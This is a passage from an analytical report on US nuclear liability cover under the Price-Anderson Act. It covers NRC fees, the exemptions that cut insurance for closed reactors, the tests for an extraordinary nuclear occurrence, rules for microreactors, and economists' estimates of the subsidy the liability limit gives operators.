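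The pools' minimum for minor facilities was about $253 per million, compared with $0.20 for the university reactor. Some of the difference pays for insurers' profit, taxes and brokers, which the NRC's fee does not need to cover. ANI's refunds narrow the gap, but even if it refunded 70 per cent of the premium, as it did for premiums paid in 2008, its net price for a large reactor would be about $660 per million.

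The $1,000 fee for the premium guarantee also looks cheap. The guarantee is similar to a bank's commitment to keep a loan ready, because the NRC would be lending the licensee money that the licensee must repay. At the lowest rate that banks charged for such commitments in the 1950s, a guarantee of $158 million would cost $395,000 a year.

### The NRC's 2021 review

The draft that Hanson approved lists the advantages and drawbacks of federal indemnity. One advantage is that governments usually have excellent credit and can find the money if claims exceed expectations. Another is that the indemnity costs the industry less than extra insurance would, which reduces the pressure to close plants.

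One drawback is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay. The NRC's analysts considered the problem minor for small accidents, because operators must insure against them. They thought it more serious for large releases, because an operator's liability may be the same however far the contamination spreads. An edit to the draft appears to have replaced "little" with "reduced" in describing the operator's financial incentive to prevent such releases.

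The argument about small accidents is weak, because an insured operator does not pay those claims either. They affect it only through its premiums and refunds. The argument about large releases also applies to large reactors that have no indemnity, whose liability the law caps anyway.

The analysts also objected that indemnity conflicts with the principle that polluters should pay, and that compensation beyond the legal limit would depend on Congress and might come late. The second objection applies to Congress's promise to consider further help, not to the indemnity, which is a contract that already commits the government.

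According to the draft, most countries with nuclear power do not add public money to what operators must provide. But some governments provide financial backing for other long-term risks, such as underground carbon dioxide storage in Canada, France and Britain.

The NRC saw no need to restore the indemnity for large reactors, but it recommended revisiting the question if many of them closed and the money available fell sharply. In 1975, when Congress began replacing the indemnity with retrospective premiums, Senator John Tunney argued that it had been meant to give a young industry time to build a safety record and grow strong enough to carry its own risks.

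The agency considered only whether to keep collecting the fee from large reactors, and the draft does not propose matching the fee to the risk the government carries. Collecting $100 costs the NRC about $45. The analysts thought the agency could drop or change the charge through its own rules, but it had not decided by the time of the draft. In August 2026 the schedule still included the $100 minimum and the $1,000 fee.

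### Whether the fee has ever reflected accident risk

The fee has always depended on a reactor's size, a rough measure of exposure, rather than on how likely an accident is. Congress fixed the rate for commercial reactors, so the NRC could not have charged a badly run plant more. It may reduce the fee for these reactors only if they carry more insurance.

The NRC has more freedom in setting fees for reactors licensed for research and medical use. Congress told it to write fee criteria for these reactors based on almost the same factors as for financial protection, including the facility's location and purpose. The NRC counts nearby residents when it sets the insurance requirement, but it applies the ordinary fee schedule to research reactors, so their fee depends only on their size.

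Under the 1977 scale, the fee per million dollars of cover also rose as the indemnity shrank. A 3,000 MWt reactor would have paid $180 per million with the full $500 million of indemnity, and $343 per million with the $105 million left in 1978. The rate should have fallen, because private insurance and the other reactors' premiums would be used first, making the government's remaining share less likely to be needed. ANI's early underwriters, by contrast, charged less per million for the higher layers of cover.

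The NRC did not base the minimum charge for large reactors on accident risk either. In 1977 it justified the charge by its work in guaranteeing the retrospective premiums and judging whether licensees could pay them.

The price could still be about right by chance. At $7,500 a year for $500 million of cover, fees would pay for one full loss about every 67,000 years. The draft summarises the licensees' own calculations for five large plants, in which the costliest accidents happen between once in 135,000 and once in 1.5 million years per reactor. Smaller accidents that would still use up $55.5 million of insurance must be more frequent, and a new small reactor might be safer or less safe than those plants. Neither the Act nor the NRC's schedule ties the $30 rate to any such estimate, so a reactor's fee would stay the same even if its licensee calculated that it had become ten times safer.

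## When the NRC assesses risk case by case

A few of the NRC's decisions under the Price-Anderson Act require it to judge how dangerous a particular plant is, though the indemnity fee and the caps on deferred premiums do not. The most common such decision arises when a reactor closes permanently and its owner no longer wants to carry an operating plant's coverage.

### Why a closed reactor needs less cover

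Part 140 does not set a lower amount of financial protection for a large reactor that has shut down. An owner who wants one must apply for an exemption under section 140.8, which lets the NRC waive any requirement in Part 140 if the waiver is "authorized by law" and "otherwise in the public interest". Section 140.8 does not specify how to measure hazard or how much protection to require, so the agency has had to develop both the measure and the amount.

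The legal argument for a reduction is that Congress required the maximum insurance only for reactors with a rated capacity of 100 MWe or more, and a closed reactor's licence no longer gives it a rated capacity. The practical argument is that permanently removing the fuel from the reactor rules out many of the most severe accidents in an operating plant's safety analysis, which reduces the risk of claims from the public. In a December 2023 exemption for Palisades, a plant in Michigan, the NRC explained that these accidents damage the fuel in the reactor and release large quantities of fission products, the radioactive remains of split atoms.

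The spent fuel usually stays on site for years, first in a pool of water and later in sealed dry casks. Most of the remaining danger comes from the fuel in the pool.

### The Vermont Yankee exemption

Entergy applied on 17 April 2014 to cut Vermont Yankee's primary cover from $375 million to $100 million and to withdraw from the secondary layer, according to the NRC. It closed the plant, a single reactor in the small town of Vernon, on 29 December. The reduction could take effect no earlier than 15 April 2016, about fifteen and a half months after the reactor stopped. Entergy chose that date by calculating how fast its used fuel would cool.

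Used fuel keeps producing heat as its radioactive material decays. If its storage pool drained, the fuel could become hot enough for its zirconium alloy casing to catch fire. Burning zirconium gives off more heat, so the fire could spread through the stored fuel and send radioactive material beyond the site.

The NRC's test assumes that the pool loses all its water at once and that the fuel loses no heat to its surroundings. The analyst then calculates how long the hottest fuel would take to reach 900 °C, a temperature at which a fire could sustain itself:

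time to reach 900 °C = (heat needed to warm the fuel by one degree × temperature rise) ÷ rate at which the fuel produces heat

Fuel produces less heat as it ages, so it takes longer to reach 900 °C. The NRC looks for at least ten hours. Fuel that starts at 30 °C has to warm by 870 degrees, so it meets this criterion if it warms by no more than 87 degrees an hour. Entergy calculated that Vermont Yankee's fuel would meet it 15.4 months after shutdown, and the NRC's staff accepted this.

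The staff considered ten hours enough for workers to refill or spray the pool and, if they failed, for local officials to move people away. The heat calculation is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes the fuel loses no heat to the air, when even badly damaged fuel would lose some. The assumption about the workers is less pessimistic, because an earthquake strong enough to drain the pool might also block the roads or wreck the pumps, which the calculation does not cover.

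VermontBiz's *Feds OK big drop in Vermont Yankee insurance* reports that the NRC called a fire "highly unlikely" and found that the risk would keep falling with time. It also says the NRC decided that the remaining risk no longer justified a $1 billion policy. That figure matches the plant's separate property insurance for cleanup, which the NRC reduced for the same reason, rather than its liability cover.

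The exemption let Entergy leave the secondary layer, so it no longer faced a possible charge of up to $121.3 million, the cap at the time, for an accident at another company's reactor. People living near Vermont Yankee lost access to the billions of dollars in that layer and were left with $100 million of insurance and the federal indemnity above it.

### The same sum for every plant

The NRC applied a general figure for closed reactors, $100 million, to Vermont Yankee rather than calculating one from the plant's fuel, location or neighbours. Its staff proposed the figure in a December 1996 paper, and the commissioners supported it the following month. The NRC also used it in later exemptions, including those for Pilgrim (requested in March 2019), Duane Arnold (NRC, *NextEra Energy Duane Arnold, LLC; Duane Arnold Energy Center*, 2021) and Indian Point (NRC, *Indian Point Energy Center; Exemption*,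 2023).

| Plant | State | Primary cover before | Primary cover after | Secondary layer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont Yankee | Vermont | $375 million | $100 million | None |
| Pilgrim | Massachusetts | $450 million | $100 million | None |
| Duane Arnold | Iowa | $450 million | $100 million | None |
| Indian Point | New York | $450 million | $100 million | None |

The NRC's judgment about hazard determines when an owner may reduce its coverage but has no effect on the amount. Indian Point, which had three reactors and stands about 25 miles north of New York City, needs the same coverage as a single reactor in rural Vermont. The $100 million was half of what an operating reactor had to carry in 1996 and is now a fifth, and consumer prices have roughly doubled since then.

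An exemption can be temporary. The NRC allowed Palisades to return to operating status in August 2025, so the requirements for an operating reactor apply to it again. NextEra plans to restart Duane Arnold.

### The rule that would have replaced exemptions

No rule has codified this practice, although the NRC has been working on one since December 2014. In March 2022 it published a proposal that would have let a boiling-water reactor reduce its cover ten months after shutdown and a pressurised-water reactor after sixteen, if the fuel met certain conditions. Vermont Yankee was a boiling-water reactor, and the proposed ten months would have been more than five months shorter than the period Entergy calculated.

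In January 2024 the staff sent the commissioners a final version, which the NRC said would change eight parts of its regulations, including Part 140. One aim of the text, *Regulatory Improvements for Production and Utilization Facilities Transitioning to Decommissioning*, is to reduce the need for exemptions. Two years later the agency still planned to issue it, and the NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) listed a publication date of 31 August 2026.

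Instead, the commissioners let the staff withdraw the paper on 11 June. The NRC's *Staff Requirements Memorandum SECY-24-0011* (2026) explains that the agency is rewriting many of its rules under Executive Order 14300, which is meant to speed up reactor licensing, and expected the new rules to affect this one.

The replacement may not deal with insurance. In September the NRC proposed an overhaul of reactor licensing and oversight that would also clarify the requirements for closing plants. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists the use of decommissioning funds among the main changes, but not liability cover. A separate July proposal, which POWER Magazine described as unusually broad, covers decommissioning funding but does not amend Part 140. The final September rule is due on 31 March 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's summary of the agency's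 schedule, *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). As of December 2026, the owner of a closed reactor still has to ask for an exemption.

### Declaring an extraordinary nuclear occurrence

After an accident, the NRC may have to judge how serious the release was and whether to declare an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. A declaration removes most of the defendants' usual defences, but claimants must still settle or sue. Without one, claimants must prove whatever state law requires and overcome any defence it allows.

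The commissioners can begin the inquiry themselves, or an affected person, a licensee or an insurer can petition for one. If the NRC does not expect to have enough information within seven days of learning of the event, it publishes a notice asking for more. It then has 90 days to decide. If the deadline passes without a decision or an extension, the event does not count as extraordinary, which benefits the defendants.

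An event must pass a release test and a damage test. Under the release test in section 140.84, it is enough that someone off site received, or could have received, more than one of these doses:

| Part of the body | Dose in rem |
|---|---|
| Whole body | 20 |
| Bone marrow | 20 |
| Thyroid | 30 |
| Other organs or tissues | 30 |
| Skin | 60 |

A rem is a unit of radiation dose. The NRC normally allows a plant to expose a member of the public to no more than 0.1 rem a year, so the whole-body threshold is 200 times the annual limit. An event can also meet the test by contaminating at least 100 square metres of off-site land above set levels. Those levels are ten times higher on adjoining land that the licensee owns or leases. For transport accidents, contamination of any area counts if it exceeds the lower levels.

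The NRC states in its rules that these numbers are administrative triggers, not the levels at which radiation begins to cause harm. It wanted to confirm that something exceptional had happened before it took away legal defences.

The damage test in section 140.85 requires one of the following:

- Within 30 days, five or more people off site die or enter hospital with clinical evidence of injury from nuclear material.
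- One person suffers at least $2.5 million of damage, or everyone together suffers at least $5 million.
- At least 50 people each suffer $5,000 or more of damage, and the total reaches $1 million.

Damage here means the cost of restoring property, the loss of its use or value, and money lost by taking steps to avoid radiation, such as evacuating. It does not include cancers that appear years later, so a release likely to cause hundreds of them would meet the test only if it also caused early injuries or enough financial loss.

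The dollar amounts date from 1968, when the AEC wrote the test. Consumer prices have risen about ninefold since then, so $5 million today is worth about $550,000 in 1968 dollars, and an accident can reach them much more easily. Inflation does not affect the dose thresholds, so the release test is now the main obstacle.

### The decision on Three Mile Island

The NRC has made this determination for one major accident, at Three Mile Island. The accident began on 28 March 1979, and the commissioners opened the inquiry in July. A panel of senior staff reported the following January that the release had not met the first test. The panel did not have enough information for a firm finding on damage, but it recommended against a declaration because an event must pass both tests. The commissioners agreed in April 1980.

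Officials estimated that the highest dose anyone off site could have received from the release was below 0.1 rem, less than 1/200 of the whole-body threshold.

The accident probably did pass the damage test. Tens of thousands of people left the area, and financial loss from protective measures counts as damage. Insurers eventually paid $71 million. Some of that went to legal costs and claims that might not have qualified, but the threshold was only $5 million.

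That is a problem for the reasoning in Part 140. The AEC set the release thresholds low enough that it considered substantial damage "extremely unlikely" without a release above them. It seems not to have expected such a costly evacuation after such a small release of radiation. Under the current rule, an accident can disrupt a whole region and still leave its residents with the ordinary burden of proving fault.

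A declaration might not have changed the outcome of the injury lawsuits, however. In 1996 a federal judge dismissed the test cases because the plaintiffs lacked adequate evidence that they had received harmful doses. With a declaration, they would not have had to argue over whether the operator was at fault, but they would still have had to prove that radiation made them ill.

### Uranium enrichment plants

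Enrichment plants raise the proportion of the uranium isotope that reactors use as fuel. Part 140 sets no amount of insurance for these plants, so the NRC has to choose the amount without a formula or a market maximum to follow. The applicant must prove that it has the insurance before it receives its licence.

Most enrichment plants process uranium hexafluoride, which reacts with moisture in the air to form a toxic, corrosive acid. Section 140.13b therefore requires insurance against harm from the toxic and explosive properties of uranium compounds as well as from their radioactivity.

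Congress excluded enrichment plants built after 1990 from the rest of Price-Anderson, so their operators have no federal indemnity and no limit on liability. If the NRC requires too little insurance, victims can pursue the company's other assets but cannot draw on an industry fund or federal indemnity. That mistake could therefore cost victims more than it would at a small reactor, where the indemnity would cover most of the shortfall.

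The NRC may soon change some of these provisions. In June 2026 it proposed new licensing rules for nuclear materials and fuel facilities, along with amendments to Part 140. *NRC Proposes Licensing Rewrite for Advanced Nuclear Fuel Infrastructure* (Patel, 2026) describes the proposal as revising several regulatory handoffs outside the reactor licence. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's timeline gives 2 February 2027 for the final rule.

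### What Part 53 changed

Part 53 is a new licensing route for commercial reactors of any design. The NRC published the final rule on 30 March 2026, and it took effect on 29 April. The NRC calls the framework "risk-informed", meaning that estimates of the likelihood and severity of accidents help determine what a plant must do.

Its amendments to Part 140 do not extend that approach to insurance. Instead, they apply the existing provisions on amounts of cover, sites with several reactors, stored fresh fuel and the start of the indemnity agreement to Part 53 licences. The NRC did not change the dollar amounts, the population formula or the 100 MWe threshold.

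A Part 53 applicant must analyse the accident risks of its plant, for example through a probabilistic risk assessment, which uses the failure rates of a plant's parts and operators to estimate how often accidents would happen and how bad they would be. The NRC uses the results to decide whether a reactor is safe enough to license. It could also have used them to set the amount of cover for reactors below 100 MWe, where it has discretion, but it bases the amount on power and population instead.

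There are reasons to keep risk estimates separate from insurance requirements. Applicants produce the estimates themselves, and a new design has no operating record to check them against. If a lower estimate also meant cheaper insurance, applicants would have another reason to be optimistic. But the NRC did not need these estimates to update a formula whose ceiling dates from the 1960s.

### The microreactor proposal

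Microreactors typically produce up to a few tens of megawatts of electricity. Developers intend to build them in factories and deliver them to mines, military bases, remote towns and data centres. The NRC (2026) announced a proposal for a separate licensing route for them, Part 57, on 24 April, published it on 1 May and took comments until 15 June.

The NRC had planned to issue the final Part 57 rule in September 2026, but the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's timeline now lists 26 January 2027. At the end of October the agency finalised a different rule, which lets applicants reuse safety evidence from government reactor programmes. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described it as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the executive order. Part 57 is still a proposal in December 2026, so microreactor developers must use the existing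 routes.

The proposal would amend Part 140, but the NRC mentions no new amount of cover in its summary. The NRC promises flexible licensing, less regulatory burden, and safety and security requirements in proportion to the hazard. Part 140 needs some amendment in any case, because it lists the kinds of reactor licence it covers and Part 57 is not among them. The most likely change is therefore the one the NRC made for Part 53, which applies the existing amounts to the new licences.

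If so, a commercial microreactor would need the coverage shown in this table. The remote case assumes the lowest population factor and the city case the highest.

| Heat output | Approximate electrical output | Cover at a remote site | Cover in a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 MWt | 1 MWe | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| 15 MWt | 5 MWe | $4.5 million | $5.6 million |
| 30 MWt | 10 MWe | $5.6 million | $11.1 million |
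| 60 MWt | 20 MWe | $11.1 million | $22.2 million |
| 150 MWt | 50 MWe | $27.8 million | $55.5 million |

The population formula applies only to reactors above 10 MWt, so the owner of a 3 MWt reactor needs the same $2.5 million in financial protection in the Arctic as in the middle of Chicago. That may have been reasonable when reactors of this size were mostly research reactors, but it is harder to defend for a product whose developers want to place it close to its customers.

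These sums are not obviously too small for the reactors' power. The remote 150 MWt reactor would carry about $185,000 of insurance per thermal megawatt, while a single 3,000 MWt reactor with a $500 million policy carries about $167,000. The main difference is that small reactors have the federal indemnity above their insurance instead of a secondary layer.

### Insuring a fleet

The NRC has always licensed reactors on the assumption that companies build large ones, one at a time, according to the law firm Orrick's *NRC Proposes New Framework to Enable High-Volume Microreactor Deployment* (2026). Microreactor companies want to manufacture and deploy fleets, and reviewing each reactor site by site would undo much of the saving from doing so. For the same reason, they have an interest in avoiding a separate insurance review for every site.

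ANI still reviews each site separately, and the time each review takes depends partly on the availability of its small staff. Two hundred reactors of 15 MWt would produce as much heat as one large reactor but could need two hundred policies. ANI could probably save time by reviewing a standard design once, but each site's history, neighbours and nearby property would still differ.

A fleet also changes the risk, because a manufacturing fault could affect every copy of a reactor and accidents at different sites would not be independent. Each policy would cover only its own site, and $4.5 million would cover little of the cost if a faulty part caused even a modest release that led to an evacuation. The owner's low fee would not rise to reflect the possibility of the government having to pay at several sites.

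The NRC could raise the cover for small reactors through its own rules, as Doane acknowledged. It completed Part 53 without doing so, so Part 57 is its next opportunity.

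## How far the charges reflect risk and encourage safety

Licensees face four kinds of charge for liability cover towards the public:

| Charge | Amount | Who sets it | Varies with size? | Varies with site? | Varies with safety record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANI's primary premium | About $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor | ANI | Yes | Yes | Somewhat, through credits and surcharges |
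| Standing fee for the secondary layer | $30,000 a year per reactor in 2019 | ANI | No | No | No |
| Retrospective premium | Up to $158 million per reactor after an accident | Congress set the cap, which the NRC adjusts for inflation | No, except that a cluster of small units counts as one reactor | No | No |
| Indemnity fee | $30 a year per MWt for small reactors, $100 or $1,000 for large ones | Congress set the rate, and the NRC wrote the schedule | Only for small reactors | No | No |

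ANI's premium is the only charge that depends on how well an operator runs its plant, and it pays for about 3 per cent of a large reactor's cover. The NRC has a risk model for every operating reactor, but none of these charges is calculated from the results.

### How the NRC estimates accident risk

The NRC's main tool is probabilistic risk assessment. An analyst lists the ways an accident could start, such as a burst pipe or a loss of electricity, and traces what would follow if each safety system worked or failed. The analyst uses the failure rates of equipment and operators to calculate the likelihood of each sequence, then estimates how much radioactive material would escape and what harm it would do.

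The first such study of reactors appeared in 1975, and the NRC took severe accidents more seriously after Three Mile Island. In 1986 it adopted two safety goals. A reactor should add no more than 0.1 per cent to a nearby resident's risk of sudden death from other accidents, and no more than 0.1 per cent to the cancer death risk of people living in the area. Those risks are hard to calculate, so the NRC uses two simpler measures:

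- damage to the reactor's core less than once in 10,000 years of operation
- a large release, before people nearby can take shelter or leave, less than once in 100,000 years

In 1988 the agency told every licensee to look for weaknesses specific to its own plant. It has since built 68 risk models covering all the operating reactors and checked them against the licensees' models. The agency uses its own models to decide what inspectors should examine and how serious a fault is. Licensees use risk assessment to justify changes to their plants.

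In 1988, Congress ended the NRC's power to set lower deferred premiums for less hazardous reactors. The agency began that same year to collect the information it would have needed to base premiums on hazard.

In the draft report to Congress that Hanson approved, the NRC estimates the chance of core damage somewhere in the United States at about 0.005 a year, or once in 200 years. That averages about once in 19,000 years for each of the 95 reactors, which meets the NRC's objective.

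These estimates would be an awkward basis for premiums. The results of the 1990s plant studies varied by several orders of magnitude across the fleet, partly because licensees used different methods and assumptions. Fires and earthquakes contributed heavily to the risk at most plants, but only 15 per cent of the studies of high winds, floods and similar hazards used probabilistic methods. If premiums had been based on the results, some licensees would have paid less because of their analysts' choices.

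### What a severe accident could cost

A licensee applying to renew its licence must consider whether further safety improvements would be worth their cost, which requires estimating the damage an accident would do off site. The NRC draft gives the costliest accident from these studies for each of eight reactors. The last two columns below show each accident's cost multiplied by its frequency, first for the whole loss and then for the part above today's liability limit of $16.3 billion.

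| Reactor | Off-site cost in 2019 dollars | Expected about once in | Average cost per year | Part above the limit, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian Point 2, New York (now closed) | $42.2 billion | 1,540,000 years | $27,000 | $17,000 |
| Indian Point 3, New York (now closed) | $36.8 billion | 1,060,000 years | $35,000 | $19,000 |
| Nine Mile Point 1, New York | $6.05 billion | 324,000 years | $19,000 | None |
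| Nine Mile Point 2, New York | $10.9 billion | 147,000 years | $74,000 | None |
| Sequoyah 1, Tennessee | $12.0 billion | 155,000 years | $77,000 | None |
| Sequoyah 2, Tennessee | $12.0 billion | 135,000 years | $89,000 | None |
| Fermi 2, Michigan | $56.8 billion | 139,000 years | $409,000 | $292,000 |
| Waterford 3, Louisiana | $29.7 billion | 532,000 years | $56,000 | $25,000 |

Fermi 2's average yearly accident cost is about 22 times that of Nine Mile Point 1. Some of the gap may come from how the licensees calculated damage. Indian Point's licensee expected less damage than Fermi's did, even though Indian Point is near New York City. The figures count only the costliest accidents, so each reactor's total risk is higher.

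The accident at Fukushima in March 2011 was far more expensive than any of these. An earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and about 40 minutes later a tsunami disabled most of its backup generators. Three reactors overheated and partly melted. The NRC draft estimates the damage at more than $200 billion, including support for evacuees, decontamination, replacement electricity and harm to Japan's reputation. The Japan Center for Economic Research put the long-term cost at about $750 billion. In *The US government insurance scheme for nuclear power plant accidents* (2020), Victor Gilinsky, a former NRC commissioner, contrasted that estimate with the $13 billion then available for an American accident.

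Today's limit would cover about 8 per cent of $200 billion, and the 1957 limit covered the same proportion of the AEC's worst-case estimate of property damage. Today's percentage understates the American scheme's coverage a little, because the $200 billion includes replacement electricity and reputational damage, which would mostly not count as public liability.

The draft concludes that an American accident is not expected to do as much damage as Fukushima. That conclusion rests on the licensees' calculations in the table. Nineteen of the 31 boiling-water reactors then operating in the United States had the same reactor and containment design as the Fukushima units. In response to the accident, the NRC ordered better vents for the containment structures at plants of this type, required backup equipment for a long loss of power, and had every plant install gauges in its fuel pool. The caps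 on retrospective premiums, however, rose in 2013 only in line with consumer prices.

### The charges beside the estimates

If a reactor had one core-damage accident every 19,000 years, and each accident used up its $500 million policy, insurers would pay an average of about $26,000 a year. ANI charges a site with one reactor about 40 times that. Refunds and lawsuits over small exposures account for much of the gap, so ANI's price seems to reflect litigation and the insurers' caution more than the NRC's estimate of severe accident risk.

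The retrospective premium costs nothing until an accident happens, but a licensee can still work out what it should expect to pay. The NRC's two numerical objectives allow one large early release for every ten core-damage accidents. If one in ten also caused enough damage to exhaust the secondary layer, the expected cost for each reactor would be

0.005 × 0.1 × $158 million = $79,000 a year

This is more than twice the standing fee but a small fraction of the primary premium. It would be the same for Fermi 2 and Nine Mile Point 1, so the owner of a remote, low-risk reactor would pay more than its reactor adds to the pool's losses, and the owner of a riskier one would pay less.

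Nobody charges licensees for losses above the limit.

### Putting a price on the liability limit

Operators would pay higher premiums if their liability were unlimited and they had to insure all of it. Economists treat the difference as a subsidy, though some of the industry's defenders have denied that one exists. Benjamin Zycher argued in 1992 that the limit had no value to operators because no accident had ever exceeded it. Anthony Heyes, an economist at the University of London, replied in the magazine Regulation (2002) that if the government paid for his car insurance, he would be better off whether or not he crashed. The NRC had concluded in 1983 that the limit was a subsidy, but it did not try to measure the subsidy.

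Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, made the first formal estimate of the subsidy. They assumed that accident losses follow a log-logistic distribution, in which large losses are rare but become less likely only slowly as they grow. They fitted the distribution to the premium for the first $160 million of cover and the NRC's estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident, then used it to calculate the average loss above the liability limit. They valued the subsidy at $60 million per reactor a year before 1982 and $22 million after the 1988 amendments, which raised the limit to about $7 billion.

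Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in a comment on that article, found that Dubin and Rothwell had wrongly assumed that ANI paid only for accidents whose total damage was below $160 million. ANI paid the first $160 million of damage from any accident, however large. The premium therefore had to cover part of every catastrophe as well, so the same premium implied fewer accidents. The corrected estimates were $13.3 million before the amendments and $2.3 million after them.

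Two years later Heyes and Liston-Heyes, in *Capping Environmental Liability*, set out the two conditions that the corrected curve had to meet:

- average loss from accidents below $160 million + ($160 million × chance of a larger accident) = $280,000 a year
- chance of an accident costing more than $10 billion = 0.0000008 a year, or once in 1.25 million years

Even the corrected figure looks too high for these assumptions. Almost all of a $2.3 million subsidy above a $7 billion limit would have to come from accidents costing more than $10 billion. If those happen once in 1.25 million years, they would have to cost $2 trillion to $3 trillion on average, depending on the allowance for the insurer's overheads. That is several times the highest estimate of Fukushima's cost.

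The fitting method is probably the reason. For each condition, the economists divided the curve's value by the target, then looked for a curve that made the product of the two ratios close to one. They believed this would bring both ratios close to one, but a curve could pass the test while missing both targets badly, because 100 and 1/100 also multiply to one. Their results for a Canadian reactor support this explanation. With a worst case of $10 billion, a tenfold rise in the assumed probability of that accident raised the subsidy by only 11 per cent, from C$14.7 million to C$16.3 million a year. Raising the worst case from $10 billion to $100 billion multiplied the subsidy by eleven or more.

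Heyes raised a different objection to his own work in *Regulation*. The method assumes that whoever sets ANI's premium knows the true odds, and he wrote that "no such person exists". The underwriters' reliance on judgment supports this objection. He thought the true subsidy could be anywhere between 0.5 and 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $40 million to $2.4 billion a year for a 1,000 MWe reactor running 90 per cent of the time. The top of the range is not credible, because it would mean that 95 reactors together cause an average of about $225 billion of uncompensated damage every year, more than the lower estimate for Fukushima.

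The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis*, published in 2008, estimated the subsidy from engineering studies rather than insurance premiums. It took accident probabilities from the NRC's 1990 study of the Surry plant in Virginia and damage from an Energy Department model of a release at Limerick, near Philadelphia. It counted $5 million for each death and $2.5 million for each injury. The estimated subsidy was about $600,000 per reactor a year, less than 1 per cent of the cost of electricity from a new plant. Even a tenfold error would have added only about 1 per cent to that cost.

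The office's published explanation does not fully account for this figure. It includes a $500 billion accident occurring three times in 100 million years, which averages $15,000 a year. The rest may come from smaller accidents the office did not list, or there may be a mistake. The office warned against treating the result as a precise estimate.

Based on the licensees' more recent loss figures, and counting only losses above today's limit, the costliest accident adds nothing to the yearly subsidy at four of the eight reactors and $292,000 at Fermi 2. A Fukushima-sized loss would mean a larger subsidy. At the accident rate assumed for the secondary layer, about once in 190,000 years for each reactor, the subsidy per reactor would be about $1 million a year for a $200 billion loss and $3.9 million for a $750 billion loss.

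| Source | Evidence on the chance of an accident | Liability limit | Subsidy per reactor a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell | ANI's premium and one NRC estimate | $560 million | $60 million |
| Dubin and Rothwell | The same | $7 billion | $22 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | The same, with the insurance terms corrected | $560 million | $13.3 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | The same | $7 billion | $2.3 million |
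| Congressional Budget Office | Risk assessment of one plant | $10 billion | $0.6 million |
| Licensees' studies, costliest accident only | Risk assessments of eight reactors | $16.3 billion | $0 to $0.3 million |
| Fukushima-sized loss | NRC's core-damage estimate and the one-in-ten assumption | $16.3 billion | $1 million to $3.9 million |

The estimates are in dollars from different years, but inflation explains little of the spread. The higher limit explains some of it, and most of the rest comes from the evidence behind each estimate. An ANI premium taken at face value implies far more frequent accidents than the NRC's models do, and the log-logistic curve extrapolates from that higher frequency to catastrophes that nobody has observed. The estimates based on risk assessment are more believable than the older figures, but they depend on analysts having thought of every way a plant can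 fail, and they would be too low if severe accidents were much more frequent than the models predict.

The Union of Concerned Scientists found that utilities can buy far more insurance for damage to their own plants and for lost business than the industry says is the maximum available for harm to the public. If so, insurers' total capacity is not the only reason the primary layer stops at $500 million.

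### What an operator gains by being safer

Because every reactor is charged equally, only about $830 of the $79,000 that a licensee should expect to pay each year for the secondary layer relates to accidents at its own reactor. If it halved the chance of such an accident, it would save about $400 a year, while the owners of all 95 reactors together would save about $40,000. The licensee would therefore keep about 1 per cent of the benefit. A company with as many reactors as Exelon had in 2018 would keep about 18 per cent.

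Protecting its own plant gives an operator a much stronger reason to prevent accidents than saving on retrospective premiums does. At the NRC's estimated rate of core damage, halving the chance of a bill like the $973 million cleanup at Three Mile Island would be worth about $26,000 a year, roughly sixty times that saving. Halving the chance of losing the plant itself would be worth even more. Property insurance pays part of this loss, but a badly damaged reactor also stops earning revenue. The calculation supports Chief Justice Burger's view that a utility would suffer heavily from its own accident regardless of liability law.

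That motive is weaker for measures that only limit harm to the public. Once the core is ruined, the owner has lost the plant whether or not radioactive material escapes. Heyes and Liston-Heyes pointed out that liability adds no further incentive once an operator has reached its cap. A single-reactor owner today would reach its maximum when excess losses reached $15 billion, and before then it would pay about one cent of each extra dollar of those losses.

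Equal charges give each operator a stake in the safety of the other plants. The owner of one reactor should expect $78,000 of its $79,000 yearly cost to come from accidents at reactors it does not run. But it can act on that stake only if it can influence the owners of those reactors. The liability limit also helps make utilities willing to share the cost of accidents. John Quattrochi, who represented ANI at a Senate hearing in 2002, said he thought very few utilities would agree to pay for an accident on the other side of the country if their share had no limit.

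### Oversight by the industry and its insurers

The nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after Three Mile Island, to inspect plants and to collect and share good practice. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) summarises the evidence that INPO works, relying mainly on a 1996 book by the political scientist Joseph Rees and a 2022 dissertation by J. E. Gudgel. In Rees's best-known case, a utility had not responded to repeated warnings from INPO. INPO then took the unusual step of sharing the warnings with the utility's board and the NRC, and the company lost its chief executive and chief operating officer.

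INPO gets some of its authority from insurance. NEIL, the mutual that insures the utilities' plants, requires its members to belong to INPO, so a utility that left INPO would lose its NEIL membership. NEIL's members also share one another's losses, so they have a direct financial reason to want INPO's inspections done well.

It is less clear that the retrospective premium contributed much to INPO's success. Congress authorised the secondary layer in 1975 and the NRC implemented it in 1977, so the utilities shared that liability for about two years without setting up a body like INPO. They founded INPO after an accident whose insured cost never reached the secondary layer. Trout, citing work by Neil Gunningham and Rees, attributes the success of self-regulation to peer pressure, the public trust that all nuclear companies share, and the constant threat of action by the regulator. A serious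 accident anywhere could lead the public or the NRC to turn against every plant, which would cost owners far more than $158 million. But the premium was at most $5 million per reactor in 1979, so its influence may have grown since.

ANI's engineers add another set of inspections. According to Trout, they share their reports and recommendations with policyholders, and ANI's monopoly helps because no competitor can copy its advice or win over customers who resent it. This advice probably prevents some small losses, but it is harder to tell whether it makes a catastrophe less likely. ANI, INPO and the NRC have overseen the same reactors for decades, so researchers have no American plants to study that had one kind of oversight without the others.

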